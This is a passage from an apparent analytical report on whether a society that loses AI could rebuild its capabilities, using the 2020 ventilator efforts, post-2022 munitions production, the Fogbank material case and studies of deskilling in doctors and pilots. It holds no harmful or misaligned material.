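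Many vaccine researchers rejected this reasoning. The vaccines were much better at preventing severe illness than infection, and estimates of the lives they saved are large but vary widely. D'Souza and colleagues cite 235,000 American deaths avoided in the first ten months, while Hall and Packard cite 1.1 million by November 2021. The researchers also warned that the cuts would slow the country's response to the next pandemic.

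The cuts did not end American work on mRNA. The department said its other uses of the technology would continue, and private companies and foreign governments can still pay for vaccine research. But the department, like Jesse Jones when he cancelled the synthetic rubber plants in February 1941, gave up a head start that it judged not worth the cost. A capability that helped a society through one emergency may fade before the next, so a success in 2020 is only weak evidence about what the same country could do in 2030.

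### What kept working in 2020

The pandemic closed offices and schools, but it left machines, power lines and computer networks intact. Most of what the vaccine effort needed was already running, so officials could concentrate on the gaps.

| | Already in operation | Added or borrowed during the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Scientists and production staff at the vaccine companies, regulators, trial doctors, pharmacists | Military logisticians and quality-control staff, foreign technicians, extra contract specialists |
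| Laboratories and trial sites | Company and NIH laboratories, established trial networks | Mobile trailers and protective equipment for trial sites |
| Suppliers and distributors | Makers of vials, lipids and filters, and the delivery networks of companies such as McKesson, FedEx and UPS | New production lines for vaccines, vials and other supplies |
| Data systems | The electronic system that states used to order vaccines, and the records of pharmacies and clinics | Tiberius, a database that tracked doses from factory to clinic |

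The data systems are the best evidence that people can quickly build new ways to coordinate. In May 2020, no federal system could track vaccines nationwide. In less than seven months, government staff and more than 50 industry partners set up over 110 links between separate computer systems, and by mid-February 2021 these links were carrying about 1.5 million vaccination records a day. One of the data systems, Tiberius, combined the information so officials could see where doses were and decide where to send more.

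But the programmers were linking systems that still worked, and Tiberius ran on a private company's existing platform. A society that had lost AI might have to repair its ordering systems, delivery schedules and medical records before it could link them.

The country also had ways of coping while it waited for a vaccine. People stayed at home, wore masks and moved their work and schooling online, which slowed the virus but did not stop it. By 5 February 2021 the United States had reported 449,020 deaths from Covid-19. Working from home was possible only because the internet, the power supply and food deliveries continued, and a society that depended on AI and lost it could not count on all of these.

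## Engineering case reports: the ventilator effort of 2020

In March 2020, nine months before the first Covid-19 vaccines, hospitals feared running out of ventilators, which push air and oxygen through a tube into patients' lungs. On 1 March, planners in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) estimated that England could need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators in a reasonable worst case. English hospitals could find about 7,400 ventilators at most, including some from ambulances and children's wards. The best evidence on the British response is the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020), which draws on contracts, payment records and interviews with officials and companies.

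### Britain's call to industry

The government ran two programmes at once. The health department bought machines from its usual suppliers and from abroad. From 13 March the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, ran a "ventilator challenge" for British manufacturers. The office initially wanted 30,000 machines within two weeks. Officials later told ministers that nobody had meant this to be achievable and that the aim was to "wake up the industry".

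Prime Minister Boris Johnson appealed to manufacturers on 16 March, and more than 5,000 offers of help came in. Tudor (2021), in *VentilatorChallengeUK*, interviewed Dick Elsy, who ran the High Value Manufacturing Catapult, a group of manufacturing research centres. Elsy remembered a video call on which a minister asked roughly 100 companies to make ventilators, and nobody spoke. He volunteered to coordinate them and began ringing engineers he knew and trusted. His consortium, VentilatorChallengeUK, grew to 33 companies.

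Officials revised the specification three times in four weeks. The health department's first version, on 14 March, listed only the most basic life-saving features because the department expected to need huge numbers of ventilators almost at once. Four days later the medical regulator replaced it with a version under which machines would ideally support a patient for days. By the fourth and final version, on 10 April, doctors had treated many more Covid-19 patients, and the regulator gave more weight to clearing fluid from the lungs and helping patients start breathing on their own again. Teams that had begun designing simple emergency ventilators in mid-March now had to meet stricter requirements.

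### Why proven designs won

Elsy's consortium decided it had no time to design a new ventilator and get it approved. On 19 March it backed the ParaPAC Plus, a portable machine made by Smiths that ambulance crews and hospitals had used for more than ten years. It then took on a proposal from Penlon, a small company near Oxford that made ventilators for operating theatres. Penlon's production engineering manager, Paul Merrick, explained the redesign to Jon Excell of *The Engineer*. An anaesthesia machine recirculates gas to save expensive anaesthetic, so it needs a unit to absorb the carbon dioxide the patient exhales. Covid-19 patients did not need recirculation, so Penlon removed the unit and let the gas pass through once. The regulator approved the result, the ESO2, in about three weeks, a process it estimated would normally take 18 to 24 months.

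The Cabinet Office paid 17 teams to develop their machines or expand production of them. The National Audit Office classes eight designs as existing products or adaptations, and nine as new. Officials bought machines of three of the eight existing or adapted designs, from Penlon, Smiths and Breas Medical. They bought none of the new designs through the challenge. One of these, a breathing aid from University College London and the Mercedes Formula 1 team, moved to the health department's programme, which ordered 10,000. The device delivers oxygen under pressure through a mask to patients who can still breathe, so it is much simpler than a mechanical ventilator.

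Some of the other designs failed tests or were not going to pass them in time. Officials dropped one of these, OxVent, from Oxford University and King's College London, on 28 April. They dropped others because demand fell. On 22 April the government's technical advisers concluded that Penlon, Smiths and Breas could probably supply enough machines between them. Ministers kept five more designs going for two weeks, at up to £250,000 each, and then dropped them too. One was the CoVent, by the engineering firm TTP and the vacuum-cleaner company Dyson. The Cabinet Office believes that five of the rejected machines, three of them new designs, could have won approval with more time. Newcomers could apparently design a ventilator, but it took them longer than it took Penlon to simplify an existing one.

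An existing product did not guarantee success either. The government spent £30 million on the Zephyr Plus, which the defence contractor Babcock was to build from a design by Draeger, an established ventilator maker. Officials dropped it in June, when they no longer needed it.

Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *How can we mass produce the supplies needed to fight COVID-19?* (2020) explains more generally why starting from scratch is slow. A company that switches products has to justify the cost, check whether its staff and equipment can do the work, design the product, test it and then set up production. Modern factories are hard to switch because they are closely tailored to one product. A proven design supplies the drawings, the parts list and much of the safety evidence, so the main remaining step is setting up production. The researchers suggested that newcomers might help most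 by increasing an existing maker's output. In the Penlon project, Ford, Airbus and the others did this by following Penlon's instructions and using its quality system.

### From two machines a day to 400

Before the pandemic, Penlon made about two ventilators a day, and Elsy wanted 400. Kenward's *All hands to the pumps* reports that the consortium split the assembly of one machine into about 250 activities and spread them over several sites. Airbus workers in North Wales built sub-assemblies, Ford built the ventilator unit in Dagenham, and an electronics firm in Hampshire put the pieces together. The finished machines went back to Penlon for a final test. The consortium set up seven new production facilities, including those for the Smiths machine, and trained about 3,500 assembly workers.

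Parts were a bigger problem than floor space. The ESO2 has about 700 parts from 88 suppliers, and the consortium bought some 42 million parts from more than 22 countries for its two ventilator models. One computer chip was out of production, and Penlon had enough in stock to build two machines a day but far too few to build 400. McLaren, the racing company, obtained the data for the masks used to print the chip's circuits and booked time at a factory in Israel to make copies. The British government paid in advance.

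The Smiths machine needed special boxes to test its components, and the only specifications were out of date. A McLaren team worked more than 12,000 hours in April to reverse-engineer the boxes and build 144 new ones. Skilled people can therefore sometimes make up for missing documents, but McLaren was helping a company that still made the product and could answer questions.

Merrick thought that spreading the knowledge of Penlon's small engineering team was perhaps the hardest part. He called these engineers "knowledge holders", and the consortium took care not to exhaust them. Two McLaren engineers worked beside Merrick throughout. Workers at other sites wore headsets that let a Penlon engineer see what they were doing and talk them through it. If Penlon had closed in 2019, its drawings alone would probably not have been enough, however many companies offered to help.

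The consortium also had talented people with nothing else to do, because the pandemic had stopped the Formula 1 season and much car and aircraft work, and it used software heavily. Siemens engineers designed the North Wales production line on computers in six days, and managers used cloud-based systems to track problems, which at first arose about every 14 minutes. A society that had just lost AI might have neither the idle engineers nor the software.

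Output rose slowly at first, then very fast. The first ESO2s left the factory in mid-April, and the consortium built half of the total in 23 days, at about 260 a day. Catapult Network's *Ventilator Challenge UK Consortium (VCUK)* reports that production peaked at over 400 ventilators a day and that deliveries ended in early July with a total of 13,437. The National Audit Office counted 13,154 of the same two companies' machines but warned that its numbers were not final.

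### What had arrived by the peak

Hospital admissions for Covid-19 peaked around 14 April, four weeks after the prime minister's appeal. The table shows how many mechanical ventilators the NHS had across the United Kingdom, in rounded figures.

| Date | Already in the NHS | Borrowed from the private sector | Newly bought | Built through the challenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 13 April | 9,100 | 1,200 | 400 | 200 | 10,900 |
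| 30 June | 9,100 | Returned | 2,600 | 12,300 | 24,000 |
| 3 August | 9,100 | Returned | 5,900 | 15,100 | 30,100 |

At the peak, borrowing had supplied twice as many ventilators as buying and manufacturing combined, and even the borrowed ones turned out to be a precaution. On 14 April, patients occupied 3,880 of the 6,818 ventilator beds open in England, and officials knew of no patient who had needed a ventilator and gone without.

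Keeping people apart did far more than making machines. On 17 March planners estimated that the worst case could require 138,000 ventilator beds, but that the number might fall to between 2,400 and 11,300 if three-quarters of people complied with social distancing and other measures were in place. No factory could have closed a gap of that size. A week later planners were working on advice that the need was doubling every three days. If it had kept doing so for the 28 days between the appeal and the first ESO2 deliveries, it would have grown by a factor of

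2^(28/3) ≈ 645.

The challenge cost about £277 million, including £113 million for design work, parts and factory capacity for machines the government never bought. Even with those costs included, the average ventilator from the challenge cost £18,300, compared with £22,300 for those the health department bought. Foreign prices rose steeply because so many countries wanted the same machines. In late March the department paid around £9,000 each for 1,000 ventilators of one Chinese model, and within about two weeks it paid around £50,000 each for 2,700 more, though the later price included transport. If many countries lost AI at once, they might bid against each other in the same way for whatever could replace it.

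By mid-September officials had sent only about 2,150 of the new machines to hospitals. They put the rest in warehouses as a reserve.

### The American contracts

The Strategic National Stockpile, the United States' emergency reserve of medical supplies, held about 10,000 ventilators in April 2020. Forecasters at the University of Washington expected the country to need 32,000 by mid-April. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) found that staff had distributed their limited supplies properly but could not meet demand. It attributed the shortfall partly to reliance on foreign manufacturers and on just-in-time deliveries, which leave little in the warehouse. According to Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, federal officials rationed what they had and told states not to expect ventilators until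 patients would need them within 72 hours.

Between 30 March and 28 May the Department of Health and Human Services signed ten contracts worth nearly $2.9 billion for about 198,000 ventilators. Two of them paired a car company with a medical firm:

| | General Motors and Ventec | Ford and General Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $489.4 million | $336 million |
| Machines ordered | 30,000 | 50,000 |
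| Average price | About $16,300 | $6,720 |
| Original deadline | End of August 2020 | 13 July 2020 |
| Type of machine | Critical-care ventilator with many settings | Simple ventilator that runs on air pressure, without electricity |

General Motors (GM) had started working with Ventec, a small Seattle company, on 20 March, nearly three weeks before the contract. The government gave the order a priority rating, but GM had already said it would build the ventilators anyway (Michigan Public, 2020). GM used an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and hired hundreds of workers. Gardner Business Media's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act* reports that about 6,100 ventilators were due by 1 June.

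Ford and General Electric licensed their ventilator design from Airon, a Florida company that had been making three ventilators a day. The project fell behind schedule, according to an August 2020 Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald. The partners had to find new suppliers for about a third of the parts because nobody had made the device in such large numbers before. They had built fewer than half of the 50,000 ventilators by the July deadline, which the government extended to the end of August. By mid-August Ford had shipped more than 42,000 and could make one a minute.

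Both partnerships began delivering around the start of May, too late to help with the spring peak that officials had feared. Philips, an existing manufacturer, also needed until July to reach 4,000 ventilators a week, eight times its rate before the pandemic. The company said such an increase would usually take one to two years.

By August the government had handed out 15,057 ventilators and had 95,713 in stock. Only 1,361 of those in stock predated the pandemic contracts, so about 8,600 of the original 10,000 had probably gone out. The other 6,400 or so handed out would then have been new, about 6 per cent of the new machines delivered. This estimate is rough because some states were returning machines, and nobody knows how many of the machines sent out were used on patients. MD+DI's *HHS Ends Ventilator Contract with Philips* (2020) reports that at the end of August the department cancelled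 30,700 of the 43,000 ventilators it had ordered from Philips. The United States also spent some $200 million, from money Congress had provided for diplomacy and foreign aid, on sending ventilators to other countries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US spent $200M to send thousands of ventilators to other countries*.

### Why a ventilator needs a trained operator

Staff have to anaesthetize a patient, insert the breathing tube, set the pressure and oxygen, clear the lungs and eventually help the patient breathe alone again. Patients who needed a mechanical ventilator typically spent about 15 days on some form of breathing support. Hospitals also need oxygen, drugs, monitors, pumps and filters for each patient. A hospital can therefore treat only as many patients as the scarcest of these resources allows, and more ventilators don't help once it has run out of staff.

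If each ventilated patient needs one nurse at all times and a nurse works 36 of the week's 168 hours, each bed needs about 4.7 nurses (168 ÷ 36), before allowing for holidays and illness. 10,000 extra ventilators would then need about 47,000 nurses, or more than 23,000 if each nurse looked after two patients. A factory could train people within weeks to assemble part of a ventilator, but intensive-care nurses and doctors need far longer to learn their jobs.

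Even trained staff could not use every machine. The British health department bought 750 Chinese ambulance ventilators, hoping they would work in intensive care, but withdrew them after doctors tested them and judged them unsuitable. American agencies paid $70 million for 11,200 ventilators that were inadequate for most Covid-19 patients, and 24x7 reports that they stayed in warehouses. A government can therefore meet a target for the number of ventilators without treating any more patients.

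In British hospitals, demand for ventilators from Covid-19 patients peaked about 25 per cent higher in January 2021 than in April 2020. There were still enough machines, but Stuart Parkinson, in Responsible Science (2021), points to reports of local shortages of intensive-care beds, and a "bed" in this sense would include the people to staff it. Similarly, if AI had to be replaced, programmers might restore an older system for planning hospital care or running a power grid but find that few people still knew how to use it.

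### Two verdicts on the same machines

Admirers see the British effort as a model. Cambridge Judge Business School summarizes a study that recommends the consortium's methods for problems such as poverty and climate change. The study emphasizes *exaptation*, which means giving an existing product or technology a new use. It argues that this is faster, cheaper and less risky than inventing something, because the original is already known to work. Parkinson, who wants arms companies to switch to civilian work, agrees about the engineering and thinks the effort disproved the claim that such companies cannot change products quickly.

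But he doubts it helped patients much. Most of the new mechanical ventilators arrived after the first peak, and they were not needed in the January peak either. He argues that the 11,000 machines the government bought on the world market made the British-built ones unnecessary. He makes an exception for the mask-based breathing aids, which hospitals seem to have used widely.

The point about the world market is weaker than it looks, because by the end of June purchases had brought in 2,600 machines and the challenge 12,300. If the virus had returned in force that summer, the British factories would have mattered a great deal. The government also could not have known in March that lockdown would work so well, and spare ventilators were reasonable insurance. Meg Hillier, who chaired the parliamentary committee on public spending, told BBC News' *Coronavirus* that "we were lucky" the worst case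 had not happened before the machines arrived.

The forecast of 24 March gives a rough measure of that luck. It put the possible need in England at 17,500 ventilators by 13 April. The whole United Kingdom had 10,300 existing and borrowed machines, so England alone could have been at least 7,200 short. The 600 bought or built by 13 April would have covered about 8 per cent of that shortfall. Modelling from around the same time suggested that need would peak later, at about 72,000 ventilators by the end of November. The August stock of 30,000 would have met about 42 per cent of that need, if hospitals could have staffed the machines.

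The ventilator effort is therefore good evidence that a country whose factories, software and transport still work can increase production of a known product many times over in about three months, but poor evidence that manufacturing can rescue people in the first month of an emergency. In April 2020 the NHS managed by borrowing machines and using anaesthesia equipment, while social distancing postponed the need for more. A society that lost AI would also have to rely on such measures at first, but there is no obvious equivalent of social distancing that would cut the need for electricity or clean water by nine-tenths.

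## Slow restarts: what happened when skills or suppliers were gone

The firms that built ventilators in 2020 had working designs and engineers who understood them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments tried to multiply production of weapons they had bought in small numbers, or not at all, for decades. They had money and an urgent need, but in many cases the experienced workers had retired or only one supplier was left.

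### Artillery shells since 2022

The 155-millimetre shell is the US Army's standard artillery round. American factories were making about 14,500 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine. In early 2024 the Army set targets of 60,000 a month by October 2024, 75,000 by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025, according to The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that output reached 40,000 a month in the second half of 2024 and stayed there. An Army spokesman blamed "supply chains, raw materials, et cetera", according to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

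The Pentagon's internal watchdog then examined the programme in the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). It put output in March 2026 at 36,000 a month, about two and a half times the starting rate after four years. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives its figures for the shells' metal bodies, plant by plant:

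| Plant | Planned output a month | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The two Pennsylvania plants together made exactly 36,000, so the official total may leave out the Canadian parts. If so, output probably stalled after 2024 rather than falling.

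The main bottleneck also moved. Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* reports that an Army official said in May 2024 that explosives and propellants were slow to start up. In October 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the limit had become the charges that launch the shell, because they needed imported high-grade nitrocellulose. The Army went back to making an older type of ammunition while it waited. By July 2026 the limit was metal bodies, according to Army Times (2026). A finished shell needs all of these parts, so extra capacity for one does not increase output while another is short.

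Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army spent $4.5 billion producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025. That is about $1.25 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of 1 per cent of a $1 trillion defence budget. No carmaker halted production to free up steel and machinists. The shell programme therefore shows how fast a well-funded peacetime effort moves, and a country whose survival was at stake would probably move faster.

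### The factory in Mesquite

The biggest gap in the table is for the new plant in Mesquite. In 2022 General Dynamics was the only American maker of the shell's metal body. It could have copied its forging line at Scranton, whose method dates from around the Korean War. Instead it proposed buying a line from Repkon, a Turkish company, mainly because Repkon had one ready.

That line had been designed for an older shell made of different steel. ProPublica reconstructed what followed by interviewing 36 people who work or have worked for General Dynamics or the federal government. Staff from the company and the Army travelled to Turkey, but they never saw a full line running, and too few of them had the expertise to spot defects in the machines. The Army ordered three lines anyway. It told ProPublica that formal testing had to wait until the machinery was installed.

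The plant opened in May 2024. Presses misshaped nearly every shell, robots caught fire, and workers took turns hitting the machines with sledgehammers. Repkon would not share the passwords for important equipment, according to former employees, and machines sometimes moved under the control of someone in Turkey. Workers eventually tore out hardware to cut off remote access. General Dynamics called ProPublica's reporting misleading but did not say what was wrong with it. The Army had paid $533 million by then without receiving a usable shell.

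General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like those at Scranton. It expects to start production in 2027, and the Army has cut its target for the plant to 20,000 a month. As with the ventilators, an unproven process that looked quick probably took longer than a familiar one would have. General Dynamics also owned a factory that it could not fully operate without its supplier. A power company might be in the same position if an outside firm's AI ran its control room and only that firm's engineers understood the settings.

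### Stinger missiles

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that the United States sent to Ukraine in large numbers in 2022. Greg Hayes, who ran Raytheon's parent company, told investors that April that the Pentagon had not bought one in about 18 years. A factory in Arizona was still making a few for foreign customers, but some of the electronic parts were no longer sold, so engineers would have to redesign part of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target. The Army ordered about 1,300 new missiles the following month.

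Raytheon's president, Wes Kremer, said in June 2023 that to restart production the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile, and had pulled old test equipment out of warehouses. The drawings dated from the 1970s. Newer manufacturing methods might have saved labour, but they would have required changing the design and requalifying the missile, which takes a long time. Kremer expected the order to take about 30 months, largely because it takes time to set up the factory and train people.

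The wait was still about two and a half years, even though the drawings, some of the tools and a small production line had survived. The obsolete parts explain some of that delay, so lost skill doesn't account for all of it.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material used in the W76, an American nuclear warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to extend the warhead's life and found that it no longer knew how to make the material. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) gives three reasons. Staff had kept few records when they made it in the 1980s, almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant.

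NNSA planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning how to make Fogbank, practise at the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. The plan was sensible, but NNSA carried out no part of it properly. The factory opened about a year late because the schedule was unrealistic and officials disagreed about safety rules. The programme's manager had no authority over the factory's construction. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the agency moved the money elsewhere, and didn't resume until 2004. The agency dropped the substitute at the start because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet the agency had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

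In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. A crash effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million:

- $22 million went on solving the production problems.
- $23 million went on developing the substitute after all.
- $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

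GAO mostly blames management for the problems with Fogbank, which people often cite as a story about forgotten knowledge. It points out that the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the programme's delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise argues that poor planning did at least as much harm as the shortage of trained staff.

Bad management is a fair explanation for the delay of about one year, but that delay is measured against a schedule that already included two years for relearning. An agency that had kept its factory and staff would not have needed most of that time, so the lost knowledge would have added up to two years even under good management.

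NNSA had less trouble with another weapon, the B61 bomb. It could not make a satisfactory replacement for one material, so it salvaged the original from bombs it was taking apart. This worked partly because the military had relaxed a requirement from the 1960s and cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. If a society without AI still had its old equipment in storage, it could similarly bring that equipment back into use and accept a lower standard of service.

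### What the drawings left out

The Stinger is better evidence of tacit knowledge, or skill held through practice, than Fogbank. Raytheon had the Stinger drawings and still needed the retired employees, who could show new staff how to do the work and notice when someone was doing it wrong. A drawing mostly shows what the finished part should look like. The Fogbank records were so thin that nobody can tell how much of the missing knowledge could have been written down.

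According to GAO, NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank mainly through trial runs. Staff at the pilot plant found that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, and they adjusted the process accordingly. This kind of relearning is slow because each lesson takes another batch, and it requires a working plant.

Retired experts are also available only for a limited time. Someone who was 30 in 1981, when the Stinger entered service, was 72 when Raytheon was calling people back. Twenty years later, few of those people would have been able to help. The same would be true of work that people hand to AI. If a hospital stopped planning its own operating lists in 2027 and lost its AI in 2032, many of the former planners would still be of working age, but hardly any would be if it lost the AI in 2057. Even after five years, the planners may have lost the skill through lack of use.

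### Whether today's economy could repeat the 1940s

*Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated how long American industry would take to replace the country's major weapons. The estimate for each weapon was the number in service divided by the number that factories could make in a year. The average was 13.8 years at normal production rates and 8.4 years at the highest rates that existing factories could reach.

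The study's surge rates come from Pentagon budget documents, which contained many errors. Some offices seem to have tripled their normal rate without checking whether the factory could produce that much, which would make 8.4 years too optimistic. But the estimate also leaves out new and converted factories, which supplied most of American output in the Second World War. It is therefore a better guide to what the country could do in the first year or two than in a long war.

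Replacing military equipment took longer at 2020 production rates than at 1999 rates. After the Cold War the Pentagon bought less and wanted lower prices, so companies merged and cut spare capacity. By 2018 a single assembly line made more than 80 per cent of the Army's and Marine Corps' vehicles. Supply chains are also harder to rearrange. After the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, replacing about 1,000 Turkish-made parts, out of some 300,000 in the aircraft, took several years.

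Cancian and colleagues list other obstacles to converting civilian factories. Advanced weapons need specialized tools, new workers need security clearances, and many civilian firms have weaker protection against hacking than defence work requires. Trucks and other equipment similar to civilian products were quicker to replace than purely military systems.

Wanek agrees that copying the 1940s would be harder today. He thinks converted production lines alone may be unable to make many advanced weapons. He would train and certify civilian firms in peacetime so that in wartime they could mass-produce simple items and supply parts to the big defence contractors. Congress has considered spending $131 million on a reserve of such firms, which he thinks is far too little. America still has plenty of manufacturers, including more than 630,000 small businesses by his count, but defence contractors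 already struggle to find enough skilled workers.

Wanek proposes creating the preconditions for conversion in advance because he does not think a government could count on finding them in an emergency. A similar programme for AI would pay some hospitals, ports and power companies to keep practising how to operate without it.

### Weak orders or lost skill

A rival explanation is that Western industry was slow because governments bought weapons badly, and that companies would have moved quickly if they had firm orders and fewer rules. The Pentagon traditionally bought munitions one year at a time, so companies had the same reason not to expand as car makers and machine-tool firms did in 1940.

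Gun barrels are good evidence for this view. The Army makes its howitzer barrels at one old arsenal in New York State. A 2024 Pentagon budget document warned that the arsenal could not keep up with demand from Ukraine, which needed more than 30 barrels a month for one type of gun. Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Army was still asking companies whether they could make up to ten a month within three years. It had not yet hired any of them, whatever their skills.

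France has a different problem with its suppliers, a financial one. It raised shell production from 30,000 a year in 2022 to 60,000 and wants 150,000 by 2029, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). But Forges de Tarbes, the only French company able to make the hollow shell bodies, went into receivership in October 2026. The company still has the skills to make them, and the government is talking to four possible buyers. If no buyer emerges and the workforce scatters, France will lose those skills.

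Longer contracts help, but slowly. In mid-2026 the Pentagon signed seven-year deals for several missiles. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reports that annual capacity for one type of Patriot interceptor should rise from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030, and that solid rocket motors are the main constraint. The deals are only months old, so it is too early to say whether industry will meet that schedule.

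Mesquite best separates the two explanations. The government paid for the factory, so General Dynamics did not have to gamble on future orders. The Army awarded the work without competition, and Congress suspended many of the usual contracting rules for Ukraine-related projects. If weak orders and slow procurement were the whole problem, Mesquite should have been the quickest success. Wilkes-Barre, which General Dynamics also ran for the Army, met its target. The obvious difference is that Mesquite depended on a process nobody had proven for this shell.

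The comparison is imperfect. Scranton had decades of experience and still fell 20,000 shells a month short because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. Workers in Pennsylvania were making shells every day, so Americans had not forgotten how, but the Mesquite project did not have enough people who could judge whether unfamiliar machines would work. ProPublica suggests that the normal rules might have exposed the problem by forcing the Army to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of the rival explanation.

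The two explanations also describe different stages of the same process. The Pentagon stopped buying Stingers, so suppliers stopped making the parts and the workers retired. Steady orders before 2022 would have prevented much of this, but later orders could not bring the parts and people back immediately. A government that lost AI could likewise suspend its rules and promise unlimited money on the first day, but it would still need people who could tell whether a replacement was safe to switch on.

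## Experiments and field studies: whether people keep skills they hand to AI

The missile and shell makers who expanded production after 2022 needed people who already knew the work. Anyone who argues from past mobilizations assumes that a society dependent on AI would still have such people or could train them in time. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on individuals, usually by letting them use AI, then taking it away and measuring how well they work alone.

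AI use at work is common and growing. Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show the share of American firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI much more heavily. It said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

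These figures leave out what people could still do without AI, so they do not measure dependence on it. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines of code a week. If she still writes 100 and AI adds 400, AI writes 80 per cent of her code and she gets as much practice as before. If she writes 20 and AI writes 80, the percentage is the same but she gets a fifth of the practice.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. It can happen when experts get out of practice, when novices never learn, or when a whole occupation disappears. Most of the evidence is about individual experts and novices.

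### Skills that fade in experts

The best-known study of experts concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

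The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

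A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Share of examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
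|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. A 24 per cent fall in the odds would have taken their rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large a drop as in Poland.

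The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear once people work without AI again. That would be good news for a society that lost AI, though these doctors had never stopped doing colonoscopies and the software had only helped them to look.

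Comparing people with their earlier selves can also hide a loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a better comparison, which it calls the skilling effect:

skilling effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance at the same date if the person had never used AI

Suppose a trainee finds polyps in 32 per cent of examinations before training with AI and 36 per cent afterwards, but would have reached 40 per cent through ordinary practice. She has improved by 4 points, yet the skilling effect is minus 4 points because it is measured against the 40 per cent. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did their last set of examinations about 17 months after their first, so they had plenty of time to improve through ordinary practice.

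Researchers have studied pilots for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015) reports that the pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner and his colleagues also cite research from 1971 in which pilots' mental skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying.

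*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation and lack of practice had eroded their fine control. The two studies disagree about hand skills, but both found some loss of skill among professionals who still sat at the controls. Casner told Inside Science that "the more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets", because pilots do less and less of the flying. Someone whose job AI had taken over completely would get even less practice than these pilots.

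### Skills that novices never acquire

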